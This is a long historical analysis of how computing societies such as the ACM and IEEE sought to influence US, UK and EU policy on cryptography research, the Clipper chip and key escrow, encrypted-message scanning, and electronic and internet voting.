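The study group rejected compulsory submission of papers, partly because it could not judge how much secrecy the country needed and partly because it expected more cooperation from volunteers. A draft of September 1980 still allowed the government to try to block a paper after a review. The final proposal, in early 1981, left the decision to the author and the journal. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, an appendix to a National Academies report, describes the procedure:

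1. The NSA would consult the technical societies and decide which areas of research it wanted to see.
2. It would invite authors in those areas to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal.
3. It would promptly return each manuscript with any changes, deletions or delays it proposed, and explain them as far as it could.
4. An author who disagreed could ask for a review by a committee of five, two appointed by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser.
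5. The author and publisher could still reject the advice, and they could also decline to take part at all.

The new scheme improved on the informal reviews that were already happening. Cipher Deavours, an editor of the journal Cryptologia, told the House subcommittee that he had sent the NSA his own 100-page paper on how Polish mathematicians had broken German Enigma messages before the Second World War. He asked for a reply in about two weeks. About three months later, an official telephoned and asked him not to publish because "it would hurt us". Deavours was willing to withhold the paper but wanted a decent reason. Under the new scheme, he could have expected a quicker answer, perhaps with an explanation, and a chance to appeal.

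Davida was the only member to reject the proposal, and he wrote a minority report against any restraint. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to working systems. He had told Congress in 1980 that a programmer with a microprocessor could quickly turn a theoretical procedure into a machine that encrypted messages. A rule aimed only at applications would therefore also restrict research in mathematics and computer science. Davida also feared that a voluntary system would be a step towards a compulsory one, and that the NSA would cite the group's report as evidence that controls were necessary.

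Other researchers shared his concern about principle. The NSF's advisory committee on mathematics and computing called the scheme a "direct and serious threat" to the foundation's job of promoting basic research, according to *A 'threat' to free research*, a June 1981 comment piece in the Christian Science Monitor. The committee preferred that authors only inform the NSA of their papers, and that the agency have to take legal action if it wanted to stop one. The two arrangements would work much alike for most papers. In a dispute, however, an author who had sent a paper for information would not have agreed to government comment before publication, and officials who wanted a change would have to justify it to a judge.

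The best argument for the study group's plan was that refusing it might lead to a harsher law, but that threat was probably not strong enough to justify the concession. A bill introduced in the House in May 1980 would have let the Secretary of Defense forbid the publication of information about anything on the munitions list, including cryptography, which was enough to worry a cautious group. But the bill was still in committee that September, and Congress had shown no enthusiasm for Inman's own proposal.

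### The ACM's opposition

The ACM's representative on the study group accepted the plan, as did every other member except Davida, but the white paper from Denning's presidency opposed such restrictions. The positions could differ because a society's nominee to an outside committee uses their own judgement, and nobody had asked the ACM's Council to ratify the result. The difference weakened the ACM's objection, since the NSA could point out that a computer scientist nominated by the ACM had helped to design the scheme.

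The ACM also gave its members the information to decide for themselves how to respond to an invitation from the NSA. *Report of the Public Cryptography Study Group* (Denning, 1981) reproduced the group's findings in the July issue of *Communications of the ACM*, which also carried Davida's case against restraints. Readers could learn there that they were free to refuse an invitation.

The NSA began the review on a trial basis despite the opposition. The ACM cannot take credit for making it voluntary, because the study group had settled on a largely voluntary approach by October 1980. The group dropped the last compulsory element while still drafting its proposal, with Davida arguing against restraints from inside. The ACM could not veto an arrangement between the NSA and individual authors. Its practical power was over its own journals, whose editors could go on accepting papers without asking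 whether the NSA had seen them.

### Forty-six papers

By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers under the scheme, a substantial number for a field with only a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year. It judged that two of the papers had implications for national security, and it resolved both cases to the satisfaction of everyone involved, according to Wallerstein.

Both sides could cite these figures, which suggest both that the NSA used the procedure with restraint and that very few papers gave it any reason for concern. They do not measure the harm Davida most feared, because a count of submissions leaves out research that people abandoned or never started. Authors who distrusted the agency were also the least likely to submit. Some papers would have reached the NSA without the scheme, since MIT already sent the agency its cryptography results when it sent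 them to other specialists for comment.

NSA officials disliked the precedent and thought it dangerous to review papers for security while journals were already considering them. They worried most that a "blockbuster", a paper with a radical breakthrough, would slip through. A voluntary system offers little protection against that, because whoever writes such a paper has the strongest motive to publish at once.

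The scheme lasted about a decade. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that it "fell apart" because of the explosion of uses for cryptography. An episode from 1989 shows how much pressure could exist outside the official procedure. Xerox, where Merkle then worked, would not let him submit a paper on new encryption functions to a journal. Gilmore's internet post *Merkle's "A Software Encryption Function" now published and available* (1989) reported second-hand that a Xerox division sold a great deal to the NSA and that the agency had threatened to take its business away. Gilmore, who had a copy of the paper and sold nothing to the NSA, released it himself.

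### Who protected the research

The IEEE's most useful act was to hold its symposium. If it had cancelled, other organisers might have concluded that a letter from a private address was enough to close a session. The mathematics would have spread anyway, since Diffie and Hellman had already published and thousands of people had written to request the RSA report. The IEEE's staff were less helpful when they referred authors to the State Department, and the speakers had to look elsewhere for legal protection.

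Most of the institutional support for researchers came from universities. Stanford promised to defend Hellman, and MIT won a change in the government's grant terms. In August 1980 the NSF told Adleman that it would not pay for parts of his research because the NSA wanted to fund them. Adleman refused the NSA's money, fearing that the agency might classify his results. The NSF approved his grant in December, but the award required him to report any results that might need classification and let the foundation delay their publication for up to 60 days. MIT objected and negotiated new language before Rivest accepted his own grant in September 1981. The evidence of influence is stronger for MIT than for the ACM or the IEEE, because MIT objected to a particular clause and the NSF then rewrote it. Unlike the societies, Adleman and Rivest could also turn down the grants.

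Courts played little direct part. By 1980 no judge had reviewed whether a secrecy order was justified, and the closest ruling on export law, in 1978, concerned data on missile parts. But the prospect of a constitutional case shaped the Justice Department's opinion and Schwartz's advice to Hellman. Judges did not rule on the export of cryptographic code until the 1990s, when Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued the government.

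Diffie and Landau, in *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy*, argue that the NSA had hoped the study group would recommend legal restraints, and they call the agency's attempt to control research a dramatic failure. The societies' nominees contributed to that failure by rejecting mandatory restraints, but they probably did not cause it, since Congress was unwilling to legislate and the Justice Department doubted it could defend the existing rules. Without the study group, the NSA would most likely have continued to ask authors privately for changes, as it had with Deavours.

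The NSA then shifted its attention from papers to products. American computer companies made more than half their sales abroad, and building one version for export and a stronger one for home was expensive. Export restrictions therefore let the government weaken the encryption Americans bought without telling researchers what to publish. This worked well until the 1990s, when growing demand for secure communications led the government to propose key escrow, under which it would hold copies of the keys.

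## The Clipper chip and later demands for access to encrypted data

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that would let customers encrypt their telephone calls with the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher the government had adopted for its own use in 1977. Small firms had long sold such equipment, but no major corporation had offered it to a mass market. The Justice Department had feared such a product because officers tapping an encrypted line would hear only noise. After the government approached AT&T, the company replaced the DES version with one containing a new chip that the NSA had designed. The White House announced the chip, called Clipper, on 16 April 1993, as Landau, Kent and colleagues recount in *Codes, Keys and Conflicts* (1994).

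### How Clipper worked

Clipper combined a strong cipher with key escrow. The cipher, SKIPJACK, which the NSA classified, used an 80-bit key, allowing about 17 million times as many possible keys as the 56 bits of DES. Each chip also had its own permanent key. At the factory, escrow officers would register this key with the government by splitting a copy into two parts, one for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets federal computing standards, and one for a division of the Treasury. Writing 1 wherever the bits of the two parts differ and 0 wherever they match gives the whole key, so 1011 and 0110 give 1101. Someone with only one part learns nothing about the key, because every possible key remains equally likely.

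A tap on a Clipper telephone would go as follows:

1. The two telephones agree on a session key, a secret number for that call only.
2. Each telephone passes the session key to its chip. The chip encrypts it under the chip's permanent key and sends the result, with the chip's identifier, to the other telephone in a "Law Enforcement Access Field".
3. The callers talk, and the chips encrypt the conversation with SKIPJACK.
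4. Officers with legal authority to tap the line record the call and send the tape to the FBI, where a special processor reads the identifier from the access field.
5. The FBI gives the identifier to the two escrow agencies, which supply their parts of that chip's key.
6. The processor combines the parts, recovers the session key and decrypts the call.

After the last step, the FBI could decrypt any other call made with the same chip, because the chip's key never changed. Justice Department rules required investigators to give up the key when the court order expired, and officials expected that erasing it would leave a record for the escrow agencies. But a defendant could not use a breach of those rules to have the evidence excluded. For calls the NSA intercepted abroad, the department promised to act within the law but warned that it might not publish its procedures.

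The government kept the SKIPJACK algorithm secret to protect the escrow system as well as the cipher. Anyone who knew how SKIPJACK worked could have written a program that used it without the access field, so the government supplied it only in tamper-resistant chips. NIST invited a few outside experts to examine the algorithm, and they were satisfied, although they had no time for a full study. In 1994 Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories found a weakness in how the receiving chip checked the access field. The chip used a 16-bit checksum, so about one random forgery in 65,536 would pass, and a user with time to prepare could send a field that looked valid but was useless to the police. Landau and colleagues thought the technique practical for e-mail but probably not for the secure telephones then on sale.

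Clipper's supporters had a reasonable case. Most telephone users had no encryption, and Clipper would have given them a strong cipher without changing wiretap law. Illegal taps would have become easier to detect, because the escrow agencies would have a record of them. Buying a Clipper telephone was voluntary, but this was as much a weakness as a strength, because criminals could buy something else. Clipper could help the police only if it drove its rivals out of the market, as it had already done with AT&T's DES telephone, or if the government later banned them, as opponents expected it to.

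### The ACM's two documents

Barbara Simons, an IBM computer scientist who helped found USACM and chaired it, had the idea for an expert study within days of the White House announcement. USACM was new, and the study was its first major undertaking. The oldest letter in its archive dates from November 1993. Simons recruited Stephen Kent as chairman and obtained some initial money from the ACM, and the National Science Foundation paid part of the cost.

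The ten-member panel included people running the policy. Clinton Brooks managed the NSA's technical support for key escrow, and Scott Charney headed the Justice Department's computer crime unit. Dorothy Denning, a Georgetown University computer scientist, was a prominent supporter of Clipper and had reviewed SKIPJACK for the government. Whitfield Diffie and David Sobel, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, were sceptics. The rest came mostly from the computer industry. Susan Landau, a mathematician and computer scientist at the University of Massachusetts, did most of the writing.

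After ten months the panel published *Codes, Keys and Conflicts* without reaching a conclusion about Clipper. Officials could cite its argument that export controls still worked because foreign organisations worried about interception would buy from vendors they trusted rather than rely on free software from the internet. Industry could cite the 152 foreign products using DES that the Software Publishers Association had found by March 1994. The panel also described a Digital Equipment device for encrypting office networks. The company could not freely export it, and its managers feared that advertising it at home would alert foreign customers to a danger without offering them a remedy, so the company dropped the product.

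On the same day, 30 June 1994, USACM held a press conference on Capitol Hill and asked the White House to withdraw Clipper. USACM (1994) made five recommendations:

- Government, industry and the public should develop security standards together in open forums, without classified algorithms.
- A federal encryption standard should not handicap American manufacturers abroad or hold back technology at home.
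- Federal computing standards should come under the Administrative Procedure Act, so that citizens could challenge them as they can other agency decisions.
- The administration should withdraw Clipper and begin an open review of encryption policy.
- It should also encourage technologies and practices that would give users of the national information network real privacy.

The ACM issued a separate press release for each document. The release about the study quoted the ACM's executive director, Joseph DeBlasi, who promised that the panel's work "cuts through the rhetoric and lays out the facts" (ACM, 1994). Separating the study from the committee's position avoided a problem the ACM had faced in 1981, when its nominee to the Public Cryptography Study Group accepted a plan that the ACM itself opposed. The experts had only to agree on a description, which left the committee, USACM, free to take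 a position. USACM could show that it had heard the government's case from the officials responsible for it, and those officials could sign the study without endorsing USACM's demand.

The arrangement also had a drawback. USACM announced that it had issued its position "after completion of a comprehensive study", which is accurate, but a hurried reader could take it to mean that Brooks, Charney and Denning had helped to condemn Clipper. The committee was also less detached from the campaign against the chip than its panel was. The header of the e-mailed press release shows that the release came through a computer belonging to Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, which was campaigning against Clipper.

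The statement made little use of computing expertise. Its arguments were mostly about secrecy, trade and administrative law, and it left out Blaze's discovery, which the panel had described in a note. Its most telling sentence was a commercial prediction that few other countries were likely to adopt a standard with a classified algorithm and keys held by the American government.

### From Clipper to key recovery

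Three weeks later, in July 1994, the administration agreed to work with industry on a voluntary escrow system for computer data, in which private "trusted third parties" would hold the keys instead of federal agencies. The timing is the only evidence linking this change to USACM's statement, and industry had already objected to government custody of the keys for more than a year. Clipper remained the federal standard for encrypted telephone calls until NIST withdrew it in 2015, though few people ever bought a Clipper device.

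Congress had already commissioned an independent study of cryptography policy in November 1993, so the ACM cannot claim to have prompted it. A National Research Council committee of sixteen, including Martin Hellman and Willis Ware, produced the resulting report, *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). Thirteen members had security clearances and received secret briefings. They concluded that the secrets mattered for particular operational decisions but were not very relevant to the general direction of policy. Their conclusion answered the NSA lawyer's 1980 request that the study group accept the agency's fears on faith. The ACM panel had lacked the standing to give that answer because it used only unclassified sources.

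The committee drew on the ACM panel's work for more than history, but how much more is uncertain. In its preface, the committee named *Codes, Keys and Conflicts* first among three earlier efforts on which it had built, but credited the panel with no particular finding. The panel had made no recommendations, but the committee could have taken questions from it. Several of the panel's questions recur in the committee's headings: what secrecy adds to a product's security, whether escrow needs special hardware, and whether export rules restrict what Americans can buy at home. Others were also asking these questions by 1994, and Peter Neumann, a computer scientist who sat on both bodies, could have brought them with him.

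The committee recommended that no law should bar Americans from making, selling or using any form of encryption. It wanted the government to relax export controls gradually without abolishing them, and to experiment with escrow, which was unproven, instead of promoting it aggressively. The administration instead let companies export 56-bit encryption for two years from the end of 1996 if they committed to building "key recovery", the new name for escrow, into later products. Licences ran for six months at a time, so a company that made no progress could lose its permission to export.

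In May 1997 a group of cryptographers writing as individuals, including Blaze, Diffie, Neumann and Rivest, published the most important technical criticism of key recovery. They took the government's requirements as given and examined what meeting them would involve. Agents would have to hold keys for a huge number of users and products, check each request and release the right key quickly at any hour. Every store of keys would attract thieves and corrupt insiders, and anyone who got into it could read the users' encrypted data. They concluded that such a system would cost a great deal, weaken security and exceed the competence of the field. They did not endorse or condemn any particular bill. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a campaign group with industry funding, coordinated the paper, and no society had to approve it.

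USACM meanwhile took a side in Congress, which it rarely did. ACM (1997) reported in its Washington newsletter that the committee had joined a coalition of 27 organisations supporting the Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) bill, a bill to loosen export controls. The coalition asked only for the removal of a clause making it a crime to use encryption in furtherance of another crime, because the clause could have unintended effects. Four of the five committee versions of the bill's 1999 successor still contained criminal penalties of this kind.

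The SAFE bill also showed the risk of endorsing legislation early, because two House committees rewrote the 1997 version to keep or tighten the controls its supporters wanted to loosen. In September 1997 the FBI's director, Louis Freeh, told senators that manufacturers should have to build key recovery into products sold in the United States, and the House Intelligence Committee approved an amendment with a similar requirement. The 1999 version attracted 257 co-sponsors, well over half the House, but Congress never enacted any of these bills, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*.

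USACM succeeded with a smaller request. In May 1997 it asked the Commerce Department to consider Simons or another member for a new advisory subcommittee on encryption exports, and Simons joined it. The subcommittee reported in 1998 that the export rules were clearly harming American companies. That September the administration dropped the key recovery condition for 56-bit products. In September 1999 it announced that companies could export encryption of almost any strength without key recovery, under rules that took effect in January 2000. The ACM could plausibly have influenced the decision through Simons's seat, but companies with far greater resources were making the same case to the same officials.

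### Why the policy failed

Jarvis and Martin investigated what had decided the matter in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*. They asked 55 people for interviews, including former officials, company leaders, campaigners and academics. Just over a fifth agreed, and the paper lists eleven interviewees. They compared four explanations: the spread of cryptographic knowledge, court challenges to the export rules, deadlock in Congress and industry's fear of losing foreign customers. They concluded that industry's fear was decisive.

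Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the administration's committee on encryption from 1993 to 1997, recalled that "industry was the strongest voice and the biggest factor", and that officials were more receptive to its arguments than to those about privacy. Stewart Baker, the NSA's general counsel when Clipper began, doubted that academics and privacy groups would have "carried the day" on their own, but he told the researchers that "Silicon Valley plus the privacy community usually wins."

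Eleven volunteers cannot represent everyone involved, and four-fifths of the people approached did not take part. The interviewees were recalling events more than twenty years old, and some could not discuss classified matters. Jim Bidzos, who ran the encryption company RSA Data Security, and Douglas Miller, who handled government affairs for the Software Publishers Association, had lobbied against the policy and had reason to think their lobbying worked. Richard George, a former NSA technical director, disagreed with the majority and credited the court rulings and public anger about privacy. Jarvis and Martin questioned whether George's post had given him a good view of industry's lobbying. Their doubt is fair, but George also had the least obvious reason of any interviewee to flatter the companies or the campaigners.

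The four explanations are also hard to separate. Companies argued that foreigners would not buy products whose keys the US government could obtain. The argument was persuasive partly because foreigners cared about privacy. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development declined to support key escrow in 1997, and the European Commission rejected it that October. But Baker thought that nobody had examined the companies' claim very closely, and that the government might have made escrow acceptable by letting each country hold its own keys.

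Kehl, Wilson and Bankston (2015), in *Doomed to Repeat History?*, credit a broad coalition of companies, privacy groups and technical experts with defeating Clipper, and call Blaze's discovery the "final death blow" to it. Jarvis and Martin object that the government was still pursuing key escrow in 1997, three years after Blaze published. Both accounts can be partly right, since Blaze may have discredited the chip without ending the policy. Kehl and colleagues were also advocates who worked at New America's Open Technology Institute, a think tank then organising opposition to new demands for access.

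The ACM probably did not change the outcome. USACM made an early version of the commercial argument that won, but the Software Publishers Association had published research on the damage from export controls a year earlier, in June 1993. Denning and Miller had both sat on the ACM panel, but in remarks Jarvis and Martin quote, Denning gives industry perhaps the largest role and Miller describes the software publishers' own campaign. The ACM's more distinctive achievement was getting officials and opponents to agree on an account of the dispute, which the National Research Council then used.

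### Encryption policy after 2000

Demands for access returned after terrorist attacks and when companies strengthened the encryption in their products. ACM's *US Technology Policy Committee Document Archive* lists a letter on cryptographic controls dated 2 October 2001, three weeks after the attacks on New York and Washington. Senator Judd Gregg was then proposing a new requirement for government access to encrypted data. He dropped the proposal later that month, before introducing a bill.

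The next American dispute began in September 2014, when Apple and Google announced that their phones would encrypt stored data by default. The FBI's director, James Comey, asked Congress to require a way in for investigators with a warrant. On 19 May 2015 USACM joined a coalition letter asking President Obama to reject any proposal that companies deliberately weaken their products. Nearly 150 companies, organisations and individual experts signed it. In July fifteen cryptographers and security specialists, among them Landau and most of the 1997 group, published a new technical paper, again as individuals. In October the administration said it would not seek legislation for the time being, which gave the coalition much of what it had asked for. Apple, Google and other large companies had also signed the letter, so USACM's signature is unlikely to have been decisive.

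In June 2018 the IEEE's board took a broader position for the whole institute. According to the text reproduced in Schneier's *IEEE Statement on Strong Encryption vs. Backdoors* (2018), the IEEE supports "unfettered strong encryption" and opposes laws requiring backdoors or key escrow, but accepts that governments have legitimate interests in security and law enforcement. Help Net Security's *The IEEE is against mandated encryption backdoors* summarises the IEEE's reasons, including that criminals could find and exploit the access mechanism and that a central store of keys would endanger people who were not under investigation.

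The statement did not address a particular bill, so there is no single decision to compare it with. In December 2018 Australia passed a law that lets agencies order companies to help them access encrypted communications but bars them from demanding a "systemic weakness". The United States has not enacted a general backdoor requirement.

In Britain the dispute centred on what became the Online Safety Act 2023. The act lets the regulator, Ofcom, order a service to use approved technology to find child sexual abuse material, including in private messages. End-to-end encryption, in which only the sender and recipient hold the keys, prevents a service from reading those messages. In a 2022 BCS survey, most of the IT professionals who answered expected restrictions on such encryption to make society less safe. This is some evidence of what practitioners thought, though those who answered may differ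 from those who did not.

Parliament kept the power, but in September 2023, after WhatsApp and Signal had threatened to leave the country, a minister told the House of Lords that Ofcom could use it only where the technology was feasible. The companies' threat is a likelier cause of this concession than the survey. Separately, in early 2025 the Home Office secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted backups. Apple then withdrew its strongest backup protection from British users. In August the American director of national intelligence announced that Britain had dropped the demand, but by October the press was reporting a new order limited to British users' data.

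### Message scanning in the European Union

In May 2022 the European Commission proposed requiring messaging services to "detect, report and remove" child sexual abuse material, as Meyer reported in *‘The most terrifying thing I’ve ever seen’* (2022). To do this on an encrypted service, a company would need client-side scanning, in which software on the user's device checks a message before encrypting it. To find known images, the software computes a short code for each image, called a hash, and compares it with a list of hashes of illegal images. Client-side scanning requires no escrowed key and leaves the cipher intact. Critics reply that it still defeats the purpose of encryption, because someone other than the recipient has examined the message and whoever controls the list decides what the software looks for.

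The Council of European Professional Informatics Societies (CEPIS), a federation of national societies, has followed the proposal more persistently than any other computing body. In 2022 it joined campaign groups and security researchers in signing ARTICLE 19's *Joint statement on the dangers of the EUs proposed regulation*. In 2024, CEPIS's *Private communication still at risk due to planned EU regulation* called on national governments to oppose the draft they were considering, which still provided for client-side scanning. ACM's Europe Technology Policy Committee worked on other EU business during the dispute. According to ACM, in the first five months of 2023 the committee sent the Commission comments on product security rules, researchers' access to platform data, targets for the "digital decade" and virtual worlds.

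In November 2025 the governments considered a new draft that no longer made scanning on the device compulsory. CEPIS welcomed the change but warned that other provisions still left backdoors open. The common position that the governments adopted soon afterwards gave CEPIS part of what it had asked for, but many others had also opposed the earlier drafts. The Global Encryption Coalition's *GEC Steering Committee Statement on Council of the EU Position* (2025) mentions more than 500 member organisations and experts that had worked against them. In October Germany had refused to support compulsory scanning, which could not pass without its vote.

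The deadlock also weakened child protection. A temporary exemption from EU privacy law, which had let services look for abuse material voluntarily, expired on 3 April 2026 because Parliament and the governments could not agree on a permanent law. ACT (2026), a trade association for app developers, complained that companies had lost the legal clarity they needed to keep detecting such material. In June 2026 CEPIS was still urging lawmakers to reject indiscriminate monitoring. Kai Rannenberg, who chairs its legal and security group, argued that child protection is a duty of the state and "cannot be delegated to private platforms".

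The European Commission has also reopened the question of police access to encrypted data. In April 2025 it announced a technology roadmap on encryption, and a month later 39 organisations and 43 experts asked to help write it, according to EDRi's *Technical experts call on Commissioner Virkkunen for a seat on the table* (2025). The Commission published its *Roadmap for lawful and effective access to data for law enforcement* (2025) in June. By July it was recruiting an expert group to identify technical options for lawful access that would also protect cybersecurity and fundamental rights. CERT.at (2025), Austria's computer emergency response team, relayed a colleague's comparison of this goal to developing a square that is also round.

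## Electronic and internet voting, 2001 to 2026

The ACM began its work on voting machines with almost no allies, whereas rich software companies had joined it in opposing key escrow because they wanted to sell strong encryption abroad. Manufacturers were selling the voting equipment that the ACM's experts distrusted, and county officials were in a hurry to buy it. Florida's disputed recount in the 2000 presidential election had discredited punch-card ballots, and in 2002 Congress passed the Help America Vote Act (HAVA), which gave the states about $3 billion, much of it for new equipment. Many counties bought direct-recording electronic machines (DREs), on which the voter touches a screen and software stores the choice in memory, and most of these machines produced no paper record of the vote.

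### Why nobody can recount a paperless machine

Voters using a paperless DRE see their choices on the screen, but they never see the record the software writes when they cast their ballots. If a programming error or malicious code makes the software record the wrong name, no evidence of the voter's choice remains, and because the ballot is secret, officials cannot trace the voter and ask. A recount only adds up the same stored records again. Candidates and officials who doubted a result had to trust vendors who kept their counting software secret, a complaint that appears in the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Report 110-154* on a 2007 bill to ban such machines.

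Testing reduces the risk but does not remove it. Ronald Rivest, one of the inventors of RSA, and John Wack of NIST explained why in *On the notion of “software-independence” in voting systems*, a paper written for the drafters of the federal voting guidelines. A voting program has to handle many ballot layouts and audio for blind voters, so nobody can test every path through it, a problem Parnas had raised about missile defence. Officials can set a few machines aside on election day and cast known votes on them, but malicious code may be able to tell a test from real voting, for instance because an accomplice in the polling booth gives it a signal. Rivest and Wack therefore proposed checking the result instead of the program. They called a voting system software-independent if an undetected mistake or sabotage in its software cannot cause an undetectable error in the result.

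"Undetected" here describes a fault that programmers and testers missed, and the definition assumes such a fault exists. "Undetectable" describes damage that no later check could reveal. Rivest and Wack suggested imagining an attacker who can secretly replace all the software. If that attacker could steal the election undetected, the system is software-dependent, as a paperless DRE is. A system in which voters mark paper ballots and a scanner counts them is software-independent, because a hand count would expose a false scanner count, and officials could then correct the result without holding the election again. A DRE that prints a record for each voter to check is also software-independent. So are some cryptographic designs, which give voters a receipt that lets them check their vote without revealing it to anyone else.

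The definition of software independence concerns what officials could check, so a state that stores its paper and never looks at it still has a software-independent system. It also depends on enough voters reading what the machine prints. University of Michigan researchers tested this in a mock election, published in 2020, with machines that changed one choice on every printed ballot. Without prompting, only about 7 per cent of voters told a poll worker. At that rate, altering 1,000 ballots would draw about 70 complaints, which a busy election office might blame on voters' own mistakes. Hand-marked paper ballots avoid this weakness.

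### Letters to Congress and the counties

USACM sent its first letter on voting technology in May 2001 to Sherwood Boehlert, chair of the House Science Committee. USACM wrote again in July 2002 about the bill that became HAVA, and in September to NIST, which would help write the standards. In 2003 it wrote to buyers of voting machines, and ACM's archive lists letters to Santa Clara County, California, in January, the governor of Washington state in March and Orange County, California, in April. Both counties later installed paperless machines.

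On 30 May 2003 USACM wrote about H.R. 2239, a bill to require voter-verified paper records. Rush Holt, a New Jersey Democrat and former physicist, had introduced it eight days earlier. The bill never reached a vote.

A faster campaign was under way outside the societies, where David Dill, a Stanford computer scientist, was collecting technologists' signatures for a resolution against paperless machines. He later founded the campaign group Verified Voting. Verified Voting's *Resolution on Electronic Voting* said that buying DREs would be a major step backwards for a county with reliable optical scanners. That July, Avi Rubin of Johns Hopkins University and three colleagues published an analysis of software from Diebold, a large manufacturer, and found flaws that would let voters cast extra ballots. Their paper made national news, unlike USACM's letters.

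### SERVE

The Pentagon's Federal Voting Assistance Program helps soldiers and other Americans abroad to vote. Postal ballots often reached them late, and in the 2000 election the programme tried internet voting with 84 volunteers. For its next trial, the consulting company Accenture built the $22 million Secure Electronic Registration and Voting Experiment (SERVE), which would have taken up to 100,000 real votes in 2004 for 50 counties in seven states. Voters could have used any Windows computer with an internet connection.

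The programme asked ten outside experts to review SERVE. Four of them, David Jefferson, Rubin, Barbara Simons and David Wagner, published their own findings in January 2004, before the panel had finished. In *A Security Analysis of the Secure Electronic Registration and Voting Experiment (SERVE)* (Jefferson, Rubin and colleagues, 2004), they argued that the Pentagon should shut the project down. A virus on the voter's computer could change a vote before the software encrypted it. An attacker could also put a fake voting site between the voter and the real one, pass on the voters whose choices he liked, and let the others think they had voted. Redesigning SERVE would not fix these weaknesses, because they lay in personal computers and the internet. A trial would not settle the question either, because a well-hidden attack leaves no trace. An election that seemed to go smoothly would have encouraged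 the Pentagon to expand a system that might already have failed.

When the report came out, the Pentagon said it was confident enough to proceed, according to CBS News' *Pentagon Votes 'No' On E-Balloting*. On 30 January, Deputy Defense Secretary Paul Wolfowitz cancelled the plan because the department could not assure the legitimacy of the votes. Garamone (2004), writing for the military's own news service in *Defense Department axing Internet voting plans*, linked the decision to the four reviewers' report.

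This is the clearest success so far on the four-step test. The Pentagon knew of the report, did what it recommended, and gave the same reason. The report's effect is also unusually easy to see, because the department had built the system and was defending it ten days before reversing its position, and no other cause appeared in between. But the credit belongs to four individuals whom the Pentagon had invited, and the ACM did not commission their work. It kept the report in its policy archive and printed a shorter version in its magazine. Simons had been its president from 1998 to 2000, which may have helped her get a hearing.

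The other reviewers had reason to complain. Michael Shamos of Carnegie Mellon University, one of the few computer scientists who supported internet voting, told Government Executive's *Voted Down* (2004) that the critics had shown the panel a table of attacks with probabilities that were "all just guessing". Thad Hall, an elections specialist on the panel, said that the programme had deliberately included people who would call SERVE a bad idea. Jefferson and his colleagues conceded in their magazine article that nobody could estimate the probability of a successful attack, and based their case on how easy the attacks were. Shamos replied that nobody closed all the banks after the first robbery. The comparison is weak because a bank finds out when it has been robbed, while an attack on an internet election may go undetected.

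Later evidence favoured the critics. In 2010 Washington, D.C., invited the public to attack an internet voting system before using it, and within about two days a University of Michigan team had taken control of it and could change every ballot. In 2014 Congress repealed its instruction to the Pentagon to run an internet voting trial. But the reviewers had not ended electronic return, and many states still let voters abroad send ballots by fax or e-mail. In October 2006 *Internet Voting Revisited* (Jefferson, Rubin and colleagues, 2006), by the same four reviewers, criticised the Pentagon's more modest replacement for SERVE.

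### The 2004 statement and the member poll

The ACM's Council approved a statement on voting systems on 25 August 2004 and announced it on 27 September. The statement called for careful engineering, strong safeguards and rigorous testing. It also recommended that every voter be able to inspect "a physical (for example, paper) record" of their vote, and that these records be permanent so that officials could recount them.

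Before approving the text, the ACM polled its members online, which it does not normally do for policy statements. Grove (2004) reported in *ACM Statement on Voting Systems* that nearly 4,600 replied and 95 per cent agreed. The society had about 80,000 members, so roughly 6 per cent took part, and people who cared about voting machines were the most likely to answer. The poll cannot show what the other 75,000 thought, but only about 230 members objected strongly enough to say so. Holding the poll also answered the complaint from the 1970s that officers were committing members to positions without asking them.

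Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger signed a California law against paperless voting machines the same week the ACM announced its position. The ACM had little to do with the law. The state's top election official had already ordered paper trails in November 2003, and the legislature had passed the bill before the ACM's announcement.

### The IEEE's failed standard

The IEEE had started earlier and could influence voting equipment more directly, by writing a technical standard for it. Its standards arm began that work in 2001 as Project 1583. HAVA then gave the IEEE a seat on the committee that would draft federal voting guidelines, so the standard had a good chance of becoming national practice.

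Anyone could join the working group, and many industry representatives had. Its chair, Herb Deutsch, worked for Election Systems & Software, the largest voting machine manufacturer. On a conference call on 16 September 2003, the group was due to approve new members, including Dill and Simons, before deciding on the draft standard. A member from a consulting firm proposed reversing the order, and the motion passed, so the newcomers had no say in the decision. They tried to reopen the matter, but another member moved to adjourn, and that motion passed by one vote. Salon's *Another case of electronic vote-tampering?* (2003) reported their anger and an unnamed member's complaint that the activists grandstanded and intimidated the people running the meetings.

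The IEEE draft did not require a paper trail. The EFF, the civil liberties group that had paid for CPSR's work a decade earlier, objected that it did not even recommend a way to recount votes by hand. Nearly 500 people wrote to the IEEE to point out flaws, according to Scientific American's *Ballot Breakdown*. The voting members then rejected the draft by 13 to 6. The vote is evidence against the charge that manufacturers controlled the group, but it is consistent with their having come close to controlling it.

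The IEEE never issued the standard. It later took up a narrower project, a common data format that would let one company's voting equipment read another's files. The standard it published in January 2012 covered sending blank ballots to voters but not returning completed ones (IEEE, 2012), and the IEEE made it inactive in 2022. An open working group suited the engineering of Wi-Fi because every participant wanted radios that could communicate with one another. The participants working on voting machines disagreed about whether the product should exist in its current form, and under the IEEE's procedure they could settle that only if one side outnumbered the other.

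### Federal guidelines

The decision then passed from the IEEE to the Technical Guidelines Development Committee (TGDC), which drafts voting-system guidelines for the Election Assistance Commission, the federal agency that HAVA created. The guidelines are voluntary, but the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Voluntary Voting System Guidelines* (2005) noted that most states had adopted the previous standards in whole or in part and would probably adopt the new ones.

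Rivest sat on the TGDC, and in December 2006 he proposed that the next guidelines should certify only software-independent systems. Three days before the meeting, Eugene Spafford wrote in support as USACM's chair. In his letter, USACM (2006), he argued that a laboratory can check that a machine meets its specification under normal conditions but cannot predict how an attacker will misuse it. Spafford accepted that the paper trails then in use "leave much to be desired", and blamed manufacturers for adding printers to machines not designed for them.

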